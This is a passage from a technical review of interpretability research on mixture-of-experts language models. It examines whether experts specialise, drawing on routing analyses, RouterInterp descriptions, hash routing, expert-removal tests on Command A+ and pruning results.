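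To test the two hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used SAE features as stand-ins for micro-domains. They first defined an expert's margin on a token:

margin = the expert's router score − the *k*th highest score among the other experts

The router selects an expert when its margin is positive. For each SAE feature, the researchers estimated how much the margin would fall without it. They ranked features by how much more each one raised the margin on tokens where the router selected the expert than on other tokens, and kept the top 20 per expert. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

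If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features were drawn at random from 50 equal clusters, they would occupy 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters on average. The measured averages were 11.3 for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE.

That is far from 1, which is strong evidence against the idea that each expert handles a single topic. It is also below the chance figure of 16.6, which Lasy and colleagues take to mean that experts keep some thematic coherence. This inference is less secure, because unequal clusters would lower the chance figure, perhaps to near 11.

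The test is less decisive against the idea that experts perform narrow tasks, because it groups features by meaning. If an expert closed brackets in LaTeX, C++ and legal citations, its features would fall into three clusters even though it did the same thing each time. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge the general issue and leave open whether experts group tokens that resemble each other or tokens that need similar processing. Their procedure also assigns each feature to at most one expert, although a feature may help to select several, so it could separate related features that would otherwise have appeared together.

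One example of a full description is for expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which was picked at random. This expert runs on words for injuries ("bruised", "blister"), code and mathematical notation, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. Another expert covers both instructions to the C++ compiler and herbs and spices.

### Why the headline scores are not comparable

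RouterInterp, the method that produces these descriptions, uses up to 45 features per expert. For each feature, it shows a language model text where the feature is active and the expert runs, and text where the feature is active but the expert doesn't. The model then writes one description covering all the patterns it finds. A second language model uses the description to judge new passages. In a small check on 150 passages, its judgments matched those of human raters about as often as the raters matched each other.

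The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. At first sight this is much worse than the scores above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues report. But F1 depends heavily on how many of the test passages are positive. Consider a rule that ignores the text and always answers "active". Its recall is 1 and its precision equals *p*, the share of positives, so

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

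Herbst and colleagues used 10 positives and 10 negatives, so *p* = 0.5 and this useless rule scores 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positives and 85 negatives to approximate how often an expert runs, which lowers the rule's score to 0.26.

The same thing happens to useful descriptions. Suppose a scorer with a given description accepts 80% of positives and wrongly accepts 20% of negatives. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, the scorer accepts 12 positives and 17 negatives, so precision drops to 12/29, or 0.41, and F1 to 0.55, although neither the description nor the scorer has changed. In the other direction, RouterInterp's average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64 on gpt-oss-20b would correspond to an F1 of roughly 0.72 on a balanced test.

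The positives differ as well. Herbst and colleagues draw them from an expert's 40 strongest snippets, the same pool they used to produce the label. Lasy and colleagues count any passage as positive if the router sent at least one of its tokens to the expert, however little the expert contributed. They also give their scorer stricter instructions, under which a passage must do more than share a word or topic with the description.

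A direct comparison needs one test for both methods, and Lasy and colleagues ran one.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On OLMoE, the short labels did worse than a plain list of tokens, and for 19% of experts they were so narrow that they scored zero. Lasy and colleagues ran this comparison on their own method, and its advantage varies somewhat with the set-up. The conference abstract of *RouterInterp* reports a gain of 57% over token statistics on gpt-oss-20b, while the paper reports about 65%.

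RouterInterp descriptions are also much longer, which makes it easier to cover more cases, but length doesn't explain the whole advantage. When Lasy and colleagues gave the language model ordinary passages on which the expert ran, with similar instructions and no limit on the number of patterns, the resulting descriptions scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. They tended to be too vague, with a recall of 0.81 but a precision of only 0.30.

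Even the best method has a precision of only 0.47, so more than half of the passages the scorer accepts are ones the expert didn't run on.

### One strong effect and many weaker uses

The two sets of results could both be right, because they describe different parts of an expert's activity. In the 2 million tokens that Herbst and colleagues used, an average OLMoE expert ran about 250,000 times. Its label comes from 20 snippets at the top of the ranking, while RouterInterp is meant to account for all 250,000 runs. An expert might therefore have one dominant effect where it writes most strongly and many unrelated uses elsewhere.

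The label would then be a poor summary if the expert's other uses add up to most of its effect on the residual stream. Checking this requires the full distribution of the contributions *g*ᵢ‖*E*ᵢ(*h*)‖. If 5% of an expert's tokens account for 90% of the total, and those tokens fit the label, the label covers most of what the expert does. If the contributions are nearly equal, the top 40 snippets contribute barely more than the rest, and choosing them to represent the expert is arbitrary.

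An expert may still contribute substantially outside its main job, though the evidence is only two snippets for one expert, which Herbst and colleagues print to illustrate their instructions to the language model. In the first snippet, the strongest token has a contribution of 4.30 and the fifth strongest 1.41. In the second, the figures are 4.29 and 1.21. So the expert was still contributing about 30% of its peak on tokens that have little to do with the strongest one, such as a comma.

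The findings about neurons are also compatible with this view. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert could represent each of its features cleanly, as toy models suggest, while the router still sends it unrelated kinds of text. The expert would then be polysemantic even though its neurons were monosemantic.

### Is a list of jobs a description?

An expert fails the description test in the previous section if describing what it does takes a list of unrelated cases. It might still be a functional unit in two ways.

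The listed cases may share a common operation. Several of the examples for expert 2 in gpt-oss-20b involve words that the tokenizer has split, such as "bruis" + "es", "rect" + "ifiers" and the brand name "Le" + "itz". Perhaps the expert partly helps complete rare words, whatever they mean, as Herbst and colleagues report for some early experts in OLMoE. This is a guess, and code and mathematical notation don't obviously fit it. RouterInterp can't test it, because the method examines when an expert runs and not what it outputs. A better description would cover both, which would require checking whether the expert's output has the same effect in each of the listed cases.

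Alternatively, the jobs may be separate, like selling stamps and repairing shoes in the same shop. The list could still be tested, because removing expert 2 should harm the model's performance on both text about bruises and text about diodes more than removing a comparable expert does. But if the two jobs use different neurons, the natural units are those groups of neurons rather than the expert that contains them.

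A long enough list can also describe almost anything, even a random group of neurons. An expert's list should therefore have to beat lists written for arbitrary groupings of tokens. To test this, we could pick a random direction in the hidden state, treat the 12.5% of tokens that point furthest along it as "active", and run RouterInterp on the result. If the descriptions of random directions predicted new text as well as the descriptions of real experts do, a score of 0.49 or 0.60 would reflect a general property of hidden states and would not be evidence that experts are special.

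## Does specialisation belong to the router or to the hidden states it reads?

A router chooses experts by a simple calculation on the hidden state, so any pattern in its choices must come from a pattern in the hidden states. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) conclude in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that specialisation is a property of how a model arranges its hidden states, not of the routing. If they are right, a good description of when an expert runs describes a region of hidden-state space, but doesn't show that the expert does anything special there.

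### Similar states get similar scores

Their argument starts from the formula for the scores, *s* = *Rh*. For two tokens with hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂, the scores differ by *R*(*h*₁ − *h*₂), so

‖*Rh*₁ − *Rh*₂‖ ≤ ‖*R*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖

where ‖*R*‖ is the largest factor by which *R* can stretch a vector. If two states are close together, their scores must be close too. The paper's first proposition refines this bound:

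‖*Rh*₁ − *Rh*₂‖ ≤ ‖*R*Π‖ × ‖Π(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖ + ‖*R*(*I* − Π)(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖

Here Π keeps the main directions in a sample of hidden states, and *I* − Π keeps the rest. Hidden states lie mostly along a limited number of directions, so the last term is usually small.

If a router has two experts, *k* = 1, and the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), its scores are the first two numbers of the hidden state.

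| Two hidden states | Distance between states | Distance between scores | Experts selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) and (2.1, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 and 1 |
| (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) | 9 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (1.01, 1, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 and 2 |

The pair in the top row behaves as the proposition suggests. The states in the middle row are far apart but go to the same expert, because the router doesn't use the third number. The states in the bottom row are almost identical but go to different experts because of a near-tie, as in the first section's worked example.

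The paper's own data show that similar hidden states aren't necessary for similar expert usage, although its abstract calls their similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared every pair of tokens within 16 web texts, in the middle layer of five models. They found, and acknowledge in the main text, that close states always had close scores but distant states had scores anywhere from nearly identical to far apart.

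Similar hidden states produce similar router scores, but the router may not select the same set of experts for them. In another test, the researchers kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions in the hidden states of maths texts. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only be swaps in rank between selected experts, and low-ranked experts have small gate weights, so the effect on the output could be modest.

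The claim can be repaired to say that two states get the same scores exactly when they agree in the directions the router reads, but this is true of any matrix, including a random one. Those directions are a property of the router, and training determines them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick themselves find that trained routers line up with the main directions of ordinary text, and that routers become less decisive when word order is shuffled or reversed.

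The inference also has a simpler problem, which is that the experts *E*ᵢ don't appear in the proposition. The proposition would hold equally well if all the experts were copies of each other or if each did something unique, so it isn't evidence for either.

The proposition explains why experts can seem to prefer a subject. In a comparison of 100 web texts and 100 maths texts, pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. Pairs with less similar hidden states also tended to have less similar expert usage.

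### What load balancing hides from the router

The paper's second proposition concerns directions that all hidden states share. Write each state as *h*ᵢ = *μ* + *ξ*ᵢ, where *μ* is common to every token and the *ξ*ᵢ average to zero. Suppose the scores are small, so that the softmax is approximately linear. The average routing probabilities then depend on *Rμ*, and they are equal across the experts only if

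*Rμ* ≈ *c*(1, 1, …, 1)

In other words, the shared direction must add the same amount *c* to every expert's score. This changes neither the softmax nor the top *k*, so the shared direction no longer affects routing.

For example, suppose two tokens have hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1), so that *μ* = (10, 0). With router rows (0.5, 1) and (0, −1), the scores are (6, −1) and (4, 1), and expert 1 gets both tokens. With rows (2, 1) and (2, −1), the scores are (21, 19) and (19, 21), and each expert gets one token because the shared part now adds 20 to every score.

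The proof uses a simplified penalty and leaves out the rest of training, so real routers should show the effect only in part. In gpt-oss-20b, whose training included a balancing penalty, hidden states within a text become more alike in deeper layers, and the router gives little weight to what they share. Trinity-Mini, which balances load without the penalty, doesn't suppress this shared part. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Trinity-Mini's developers also used a different optimiser, and its hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress.

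Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this could explain why balancing over small batches destroys specialisation. If a batch contains only a few topics, those topics are part of what its tokens share, and the penalty pushes the router to ignore them. This explanation is plausible and fits Qwen Team's choice of a large global batch. It also weakens the paper's main conclusion, because if training can produce either a router that separates topics or one that ignores them, specialisation doesn't depend on the hidden states alone.

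### Contest questions and prompts

The paper also uses three experiments to argue that routing patterns are hard to interpret. In the largest, the researchers took solutions by 60 models to 30 questions from HMMT, a mathematics contest for school students. They ran these solutions through three MoE models and recorded which experts each token was sent to. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that together received 80% of the token assignments. To compare two sets, they divided the number of experts in both by the number in at least one.

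Routing overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same question, and by about the same amount between one model's solutions to different questions. Repeated solutions by one model to the same question overlapped much more. So which model wrote a solution affected routing about as much as the question did.

The 60% overlap is hard to interpret because the overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. If each set were a random fraction *q* of the experts, the expected overlap would be about *q*/(2 − *q*). That is 67% when each set contains 80% of the experts, as it would if a text used all experts equally, but only 33% when each set contains half. The comparison between the conditions is therefore more informative than the 60% figure.

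All 30 questions are contest mathematics, so this result is evidence against experts for particular mathematical problems, which few people would expect anyway. It isn't evidence against experts for the narrow tasks that Herbst and colleagues describe. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets would run more often on solutions by a model that writes a lot of LaTeX, whatever the question.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a chat model, Ling-mini, pairs of related requests, such as one to explain a concept in plain language and one to explain it mathematically. Routing was nearly identical while the model processed the two prompts. Once it began to answer, routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts gave no sign of which would happen. Again, this is compatible with experts being specialised. A request for a mathematical explanation needn't contain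 any mathematics, so experts that specialise in formulas would have little to process until the answer began.

The third case, the most surprising, comes from the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, where a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. To see how general this was, the researchers pruned layers by keeping only the 12 of 32 experts that each layer used most on one handwritten paragraph. They measured the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Pruning the last two layers this way raised the loss on prompts from four topics by less than 10%.

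They call this negligible, but it might not be. Perplexity, another common measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. If the loss were 3, a 10% rise would multiply perplexity by *e*^0.3, or about 1.35.

When the text also included an answer, whether from gpt-oss-20b or elsewhere, the same pruning raised the loss substantially. The 12 remaining experts therefore couldn't do everything the 20 pruned experts did, although the experiment didn't compare them with a random 12.

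Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think prompts converge because gpt-oss-20b begins its answers in much the same way, and its last layers are already preparing that opening. In support, they found less convergence without the fixed text that normally surrounds a prompt, and no comparable convergence in an ERNIE model that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. If they are right, the text an expert receives in these layers is a poor guide to its job, though preparing the start of an answer could itself be a job.

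### A standing committee?

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues against specialisation on different grounds. It reports that the same few experts, which it calls a standing committee, dominate whatever the subject.

They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each layer, they averaged the router's softmax over all experts within each domain. An expert was a candidate if it ranked in the top *k* in more than 80% of the domains. They kept the candidates with the best combinations of high and stable rank. The committees they list have two to five members and receive between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight.

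Unless otherwise stated, these figures come from the last token of each question. This is a serious limitation, because multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, for instance with "Answer:". Even a model with perfectly specialised experts could send that token to the same experts every time. The size of the effect also points to this. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee of four of the 64 experts in its layer receives 70.5% of the weight, whereas four experts would receive about 6% over all text under perfect balancing. Either balancing failed badly or these tokens are unusual. A supplementary analysis of web text should suffer less from this problem.

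The study also includes an intervention. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the researchers masked one layer's committee and rescaled the remaining weights.

| Layer with masked committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

These are large effects, but Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically mask random experts, or experts used equally often, for comparison. When the committee in layer 26 was masked, only about 5% of the model's answers were correct, while guessing among four options would give 25%. So the masking probably did more than remove knowledge or reasoning ability. It may have disrupted how the model produces an answer, which would fit a committee that handles the last token of a prompt.

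Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute the committee to information that hidden states share, perhaps because the questions have similar syntax. This can be reconciled with their second proposition, that balancing stops shared directions from influencing the router, because balancing only suppresses what is common across a training batch. A direction common to the ends of exam questions but rare in other text could still influence the router strongly.

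Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the committee handles syntax and the framing of questions, because tokens such as "the", "Which" and "Suppose" often go to its members. If intervention experiments confirmed this, the experts would be specialised by task instead of by subject.

### States, routers and experts train together

To ask whether specialisation belongs to the router or to the hidden states is to assume that we can separate them. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that training links the router closely to the experts. When the router selects expert *i* for a token with hidden state *h*, the training signals are

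for row *i* of the router: *γh*

for each row of the expert's two input matrices: *δh*

where *γ* and *δ* are single numbers, and *δ* differs from row to row. Both signals point along *h*. If the router doesn't select the expert, the prediction loss changes neither the router's row nor the expert. So the row that selects an expert and the weights inside the expert are built from the same hidden states.

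The router's row for an expert and the expert's own neurons needn't point the same way. Suppose an expert receives the states (1, 0) and (1, 1). Training might add 0.2 times the first state and 0.1 times the second to the router's row, which gives (0.3, 0.1), but add 0.1 times the first and −0.3 times the second to one of the expert's neurons, which gives (−0.2, −0.3). Ahrac and colleagues accept that training on the same states doesn't guarantee alignment, so they looked for it in trained models.

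They ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In all three models, selected experts with higher router scores tended to respond more strongly, as measured by the size of the products of their input matrices with the hidden state *h*. A longer hidden state would increase both numbers, but that doesn't explain the whole effect. In a model they trained themselves, the correlation was weaker when they paired router rows with the wrong experts. Selected experts responded more strongly than unselected ones in every layer of OLMoE, but in Qwen3 one of the two input matrices showed this in only 13 of 48 layers.

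They also intervened on OLMoE by removing the part of each expert's input that lay along that expert's router row. They did this after routing, keeping the chosen experts and gate weights fixed. If the row only served to select the expert, the expert's computation shouldn't depend on that part. As controls, they removed the parts along 32 other directions derived from the expert's own weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control.

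This is good evidence that experts compute with the information that selects them, but the median is an easy standard to beat. Removing the router's direction did the most harm of all 33 directions in only one layer, although it was among the five most harmful in 14 layers. The controls also aren't matched for how much of the vector they remove. The router selects states because they point along its row, so removing that direction probably removes more of the vector than removing another direction would.

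Ahrac and colleagues also claim that a balancing penalty "breaks" this coupling, because it sends a training signal to every router row on every token. They trained two models with about a billion parameters, one with the penalty and one with adjustable biases instead. They then measured the cosine similarity between router rows, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. In the three layers they examined, the average was between 0.57 and 0.63 with the penalty, and between 0.13 and 0.32 with the biases.

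Rows can be more similar without making routing worse. The rows (2, 1) and (2, −1) in the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.6, yet they separate the two tokens by the same margin as (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. More similar rows may share a component that cancels out, as the second proposition predicts. OLMoE's training also included a balancing penalty, yet the model still shows the coupling in these experiments, so "weakens" would be a safer word than "breaks".

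In a final experiment, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with a running average of the hidden states each expert had received, and sent tokens to the experts with the nearest averages. Perplexity rose from 15.01 to 15.40, with the extra loss mainly on rare tokens and on tokens between two groups. Grouping similar states can therefore reproduce most of what a learned router does, much as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick say. But the training signal also passes back through the experts into earlier layers, so the model learns to produce hidden states that suit its experts, and the grouping of states can develop together with the division of labour among experts.

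### What arbitrary assignment shows

In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) used a lookup table to assign tokens to experts before training, without regard to meaning. Their main model had one MoE layer with 64 experts and used one expert per token. Each expert handled about 125 of the 8,008 tokens in the vocabulary. The results table shows perplexity on held-out Reddit discussions.

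| Basis for assignment | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Token, at random | 23.22 |
| Token, balanced by frequency | 23.16 |
| Token, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |
| The true next token | 1.97 |

Assigning tokens to experts at random beat the learned router. An expert given 125 unrelated tokens can learn to handle them, and this improves the model. But the assignment must carry some useful information. Dividing tokens by position gave no improvement over the dense model. Dividing them by the true next token, which is impossible in real use, nearly solved the task because each expert only had to choose among about 125 possible answers.

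Sending similar tokens to the same expert did worse than spreading them across experts at random. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens need the finest distinctions and so benefit from separate experts. This resembles Lasy and colleagues' argument for superposed specialisation.

These were small models with an early type of learned router. That router did slightly better than the lookup table when the model had five MoE layers of 16 experts (23.00 against 23.21). *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) adds that results depend heavily on the choice of table, and that load becomes less even as the number of experts grows. DeepSeek-V4, however, still uses the method in its early layers.

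An expert of this kind is a problem for the view that a real unit needs a natural category. Its tokens are unrelated, but a list of them is enough to predict perfectly when it runs, and training has fitted its weights to exactly those tokens. Training made an arbitrary division functional, so even if a learned router's choices had started as accidents of the hidden states, the experts could still have acquired distinct jobs.

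Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, tested how much routing design affects the finished model. They trained five designs three times each, with 76 to 84 million parameters. One design, for example, sends a token through 12 experts at once, and another sends it through four experts three times in a row. Perplexity across the 15 runs ranged from 33.93 to 34.72, and every pair of designs was statistically equivalent to within about one point.

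The five designs are more alike than the title suggests, since all of them learn to route by the angle between a compressed hidden state and a vector for each expert. A standard linear router reached 32.76, although most of its advantage disappeared when the angle-based design had as many routing parameters. Arbitrary routing did worse, at 35.03 with frozen random vectors and 36.04 with assignment by position, in one run each. Both arbitrary routers also did worse than a dense model with the same computation per token, which reached 34.49.

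Equal perplexity also doesn't show that the division of work is unimportant within a given model. Two models could divide the work differently and perform equally well, yet each could still depend on its own division. When Ternovtsii and Bilak set the experts' outputs to zero in one trained model, perplexity rose from 33.9 to 494.5. This shows that the experts matter together, but not that each one has its own role.

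They also compared experts between runs that differed only in their random starting point. For each expert, they listed the 20 words its output most favoured and found the expert in the other run with the most similar list. The average overlap was 0.13 to 0.15, which means that about five words in 20 matched, while the weights were no more alike than chance. This overlap is five or six times the level expected by chance. With a vocabulary of about 32,000, the best of 1,024 random lists would usually share one word, for an overlap of about 0.026. They report a figure of 500 times because they used a baseline of 0.0003, which is for a single random pair, even though they took the best match among 1,024 experts. Some roles seem to recur from run to run, but most of each expert's list is particular to its run.

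## What fails when experts are removed?

The router's choices show when a model uses each expert, but not what the model would lose without it. Suppose expert A runs on 30% of the tokens in French text and expert B on only 5%. A might add a vector that later layers ignore, while B supplies verb endings that no other expert can. B would then matter more for French, even though the router picks A six times as often. Researchers can find out by removing each expert and checking what the model gets wrong.

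If removing an expert harms a model's French more than removing comparable experts does, that expert takes part in handling French. But the expert is specific to French only if the model's other abilities survive the removal.

### Building a removal test

An experimenter has to decide how much to remove. Silencing one expert on one token is easy to interpret, but the effect may be too small to measure. Removing a group of experts in every layer has larger effects, but it is hard to tell which experts caused them.

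The result also depends on what happens to the gate weights. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to shrink MoE models by deleting experts, analyses the case where the router selects another expert in place of the deleted one. We can apply this analysis to the worked example in the first section, where barring expert 2 changed the layer's output from (0.73, 0.54) to (0.52, 0.12).

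| Part of the change | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- |
| Expert 2's contribution disappears | (0, −0.54) |
| Expert 3 contributes instead | (−0.36, +0.12) |
| Expert 1's gate weight rises from 0.73 to 0.88 | (+0.15, 0) |
| Total | (−0.21, −0.42) |

Expert 2 added nothing to the first number, so its drop of 0.21 comes entirely from the replacement and the rescaling. If the first number encoded how French the text is, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that expert 2 handles French. Setting expert 2's output to zero without changing the other gate weights avoids this error, but later layers then receive a sum with a piece missing, which never happens in normal use.

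Exam accuracy is the most natural measure, but it is coarse. On a 25-question exam, each question is worth four percentage points, and a model can get worse without changing any of its answers. The loss shows smaller changes. A rise of 0.1 means the probability of the right token typically fell by about 10%, and a rise of 1 means it typically fell by about 63%.

### Six families of experts in Command A+

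The most careful removal test so far is Salomone and colleagues' pre-registered study of Command A+. This model has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active, and one shared expert per layer. They recorded how much routing weight each expert received on labelled texts. For each of six kinds of text, they selected the 16 of 128 experts with the highest lift, which measures how much that kind of text raises an expert's share of the routing. They fixed these six families and predicted each one's job before removing any experts.

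They then barred each family from selection, let other experts run instead, and measured the loss on every kind of text. A family counted as a module if it passed the two checks described earlier. Removing it had to do more harm to its own text than the limit set by random groups of 16, and at most a third as much harm to any other text. They applied the checks to the raw figures and, as a more conservative test, to the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals.

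| Family | Rise in loss on own text | Limit from random groups | Largest rise elsewhere | Raw figures | Conservative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass, by 0.002 | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail, by 0.009 | fail |
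| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | fail | fail |

For five of the six families, removing the family did more harm to its own kind of text than removing random groups did, so these families take part in the expected jobs. Only the Arabic family passed every check, and removing it raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Salomone and colleagues conclude that real modules are rare in this model. They suggest that Arabic stands out because its script and vocabulary are easy for a router to separate, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share machinery.

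I think the selectivity check is too strict, because it ignores the harm from removing *any* 16 experts. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, which counted heavily against it. But the limit for random groups on Arabic is 0.64, so this spillover is within the random range. The mathematics family's spillover of 0.08 is also below the random limit for general reasoning, and the code family's 0.17 is barely above the limit for mathematics. If the researchers had first subtracted the average random harm from each figure, Spanish would probably have passed more clearly, and code might have passed too.

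The families may also be poorly chosen. Salomone and colleagues identify the two experts that the Spanish and Arabic families share only as numbers 30 and 86, without a layer, and they bar a family's experts at every layer. A family therefore appears to be 16 expert numbers applied throughout the model, or 512 experts across its 32 layers. Since experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated, many members of the Arabic family may have nothing to do with Arabic. Choosing the members separately at each layer would be a fairer test and could reveal more modules.

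Some conclusions depended on the measure. The Spanish family looked selective on a set of translated passages but not on Wikipedia articles. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 0.16 on competition problems (four of 25 answers) and by 0.11 on MMLU-Pro (nine of 80), which suggests that the two abilities share experts. But the family looked selective when measured by the likelihood of correct solutions. Removing the code family left accuracy on 60 programming tasks unchanged but raised the loss on the text of the problems by 1.29. The experts might help to predict code without being needed to write working programs, though 60 tasks are too few to be sure.

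Salomone and colleagues repeated the removals on a version of the model without 4-bit compression, and again only Arabic passed under the conservative criterion. They also checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they expected to have clear modules. In that model, the top experts for different languages overlapped by 0.60, but the top experts for languages and tasks overlapped by only 0.19. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. This confirms that the method can detect separate *routing*, but they report no removals in Qwen3, so it is unknown whether any family there would have passed.

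Even the Arabic result doesn't show that these experts process only Arabic. Removing them also raised the loss on English by 0.43, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5, and Persian and Urdu, which use nearly the same script, weren't tested. The result also concerns a large group of experts, any one of which might be dispensable or serve other functions.

### Do usage statistics predict which experts matter?

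Many methods for shrinking MoE models rank experts by a usage statistic and delete those at the bottom. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict the effect of a removal on individual tokens. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five layers in each model and four statistics:

- how often an expert runs
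- the average size of its output
- its average gate weight when it runs
- how much its activation varies

For every combination, they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position they ranked the active experts by the statistic, set the top expert's output to zero, and recorded the increase in loss on the next token. They did the same for the bottom expert and compared the two increases.

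They report the result as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.23 would mean that the top-ranked expert mattered more at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% for a statistic with no predictive value. All 60 combinations were below 0.23, and none met the researchers' standard for a reliable effect. When they ranked experts by their gate weight on the token being tested, they accepted one effect, in the last layer of OLMoE (*d* = 0.231). None of the other 14 layers they tested this way showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

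The contrast between that signal and the rest is weaker than it sounds. The largest effect among the 60 combinations was in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE (*d* = 0.222). Engmann and colleagues rejected it because a second, rank-based test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, gave *p* = 0.036. The same test gave *p* = 0.019 for the signal they accepted. Both values are below the usual cut-off of 0.05 but above the stricter cut-offs that the researchers adopted for multiple tests, so a consistent rule would accept both effects or neither.

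They also say that the effects within each statistic vary in direction, as they would by chance. But for output size, *d* is positive in 14 of 15 cases, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries if the cases were independent. The average *d* is only 0.065, so output size is probably of some use, but it is a very weak guide on any one token.

A further experiment may explain why the effects are so small. Engmann and colleagues silenced up to seven of the eight active experts in one OLMoE layer at a time, starting with those with the highest gate weights. In the five layers they tested from 0 to 9, silencing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083. In layer 15, the last, it raised the average loss by 0.431. The median rise per token was below 0.02 even in layer 15. But on the worst-affected 5% of tokens in that layer, the loss rose by at least 2.6, so the probability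 of the right token fell at least fourteenfold.

So an average over tokens can hide an expert that matters greatly on a few tokens. The experiment could also miss early experts' effects on later text, because it measures only the prediction at the position where the expert was silenced. If an expert in layer 0 marks a name as French, attention may use that mark 20 words later, and the loss at the name itself wouldn't show it. The audit is good evidence that heavy use doesn't imply importance, but it isn't evidence that experts have no function.

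### Deleting half the experts

Engmann and colleagues suggest that pruning, the permanent deletion of experts, works because early layers are so redundant that almost any rule for choosing which experts to delete is good enough. The results of Lasby and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this explanation. They deleted half the experts in every layer and tested the models without retraining. Under one rule, they deleted the experts that ran least often. Under their own rule, REAP, they deleted those with the smallest contribution *g*ᵢ‖*E*ᵢ(*h*)‖, averaged over the tokens where each expert ran. The table shows average scores on code generation and on multiple-choice questions.

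| Model | Test | Intact | Least used deleted | REAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Code | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Multiple choice | 0.721 | 0.483 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Code | 0.636 | 0.010 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Multiple choice | 0.750 | 0.506 | 0.692 |
| Kimi-K2 | Code | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.624 |
| Kimi-K2 | Multiple choice | 0.780 | 0.439 | 0.643 |

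In the two largest models, whether the model could still write code depended on the rule for choosing which experts to delete. These models are far larger than the ones in the audit, and deleting thousands of experts is a much bigger change than silencing a single expert for one token. A slight advantage per token could add up over so many deletions, so a statistic that predicts almost nothing in the audit may still be worth using.

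The effect of pruning depends on the text that the researchers used to choose which experts to remove. When they pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B based on each expert's contribution on programming instructions, the model lost 3% of its code score but 30% of its multiple-choice score. When they used general web text instead, code scores fell sharply, in some cases to zero. So some experts that contribute little on web text are essential for code, which is strong evidence that different experts support different tasks.

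The reverse effect was weaker, as choosing experts on web text improved the multiple-choice scores only slightly. Perhaps the knowledge these questions require is spread over so many experts that no half of them contains it all.

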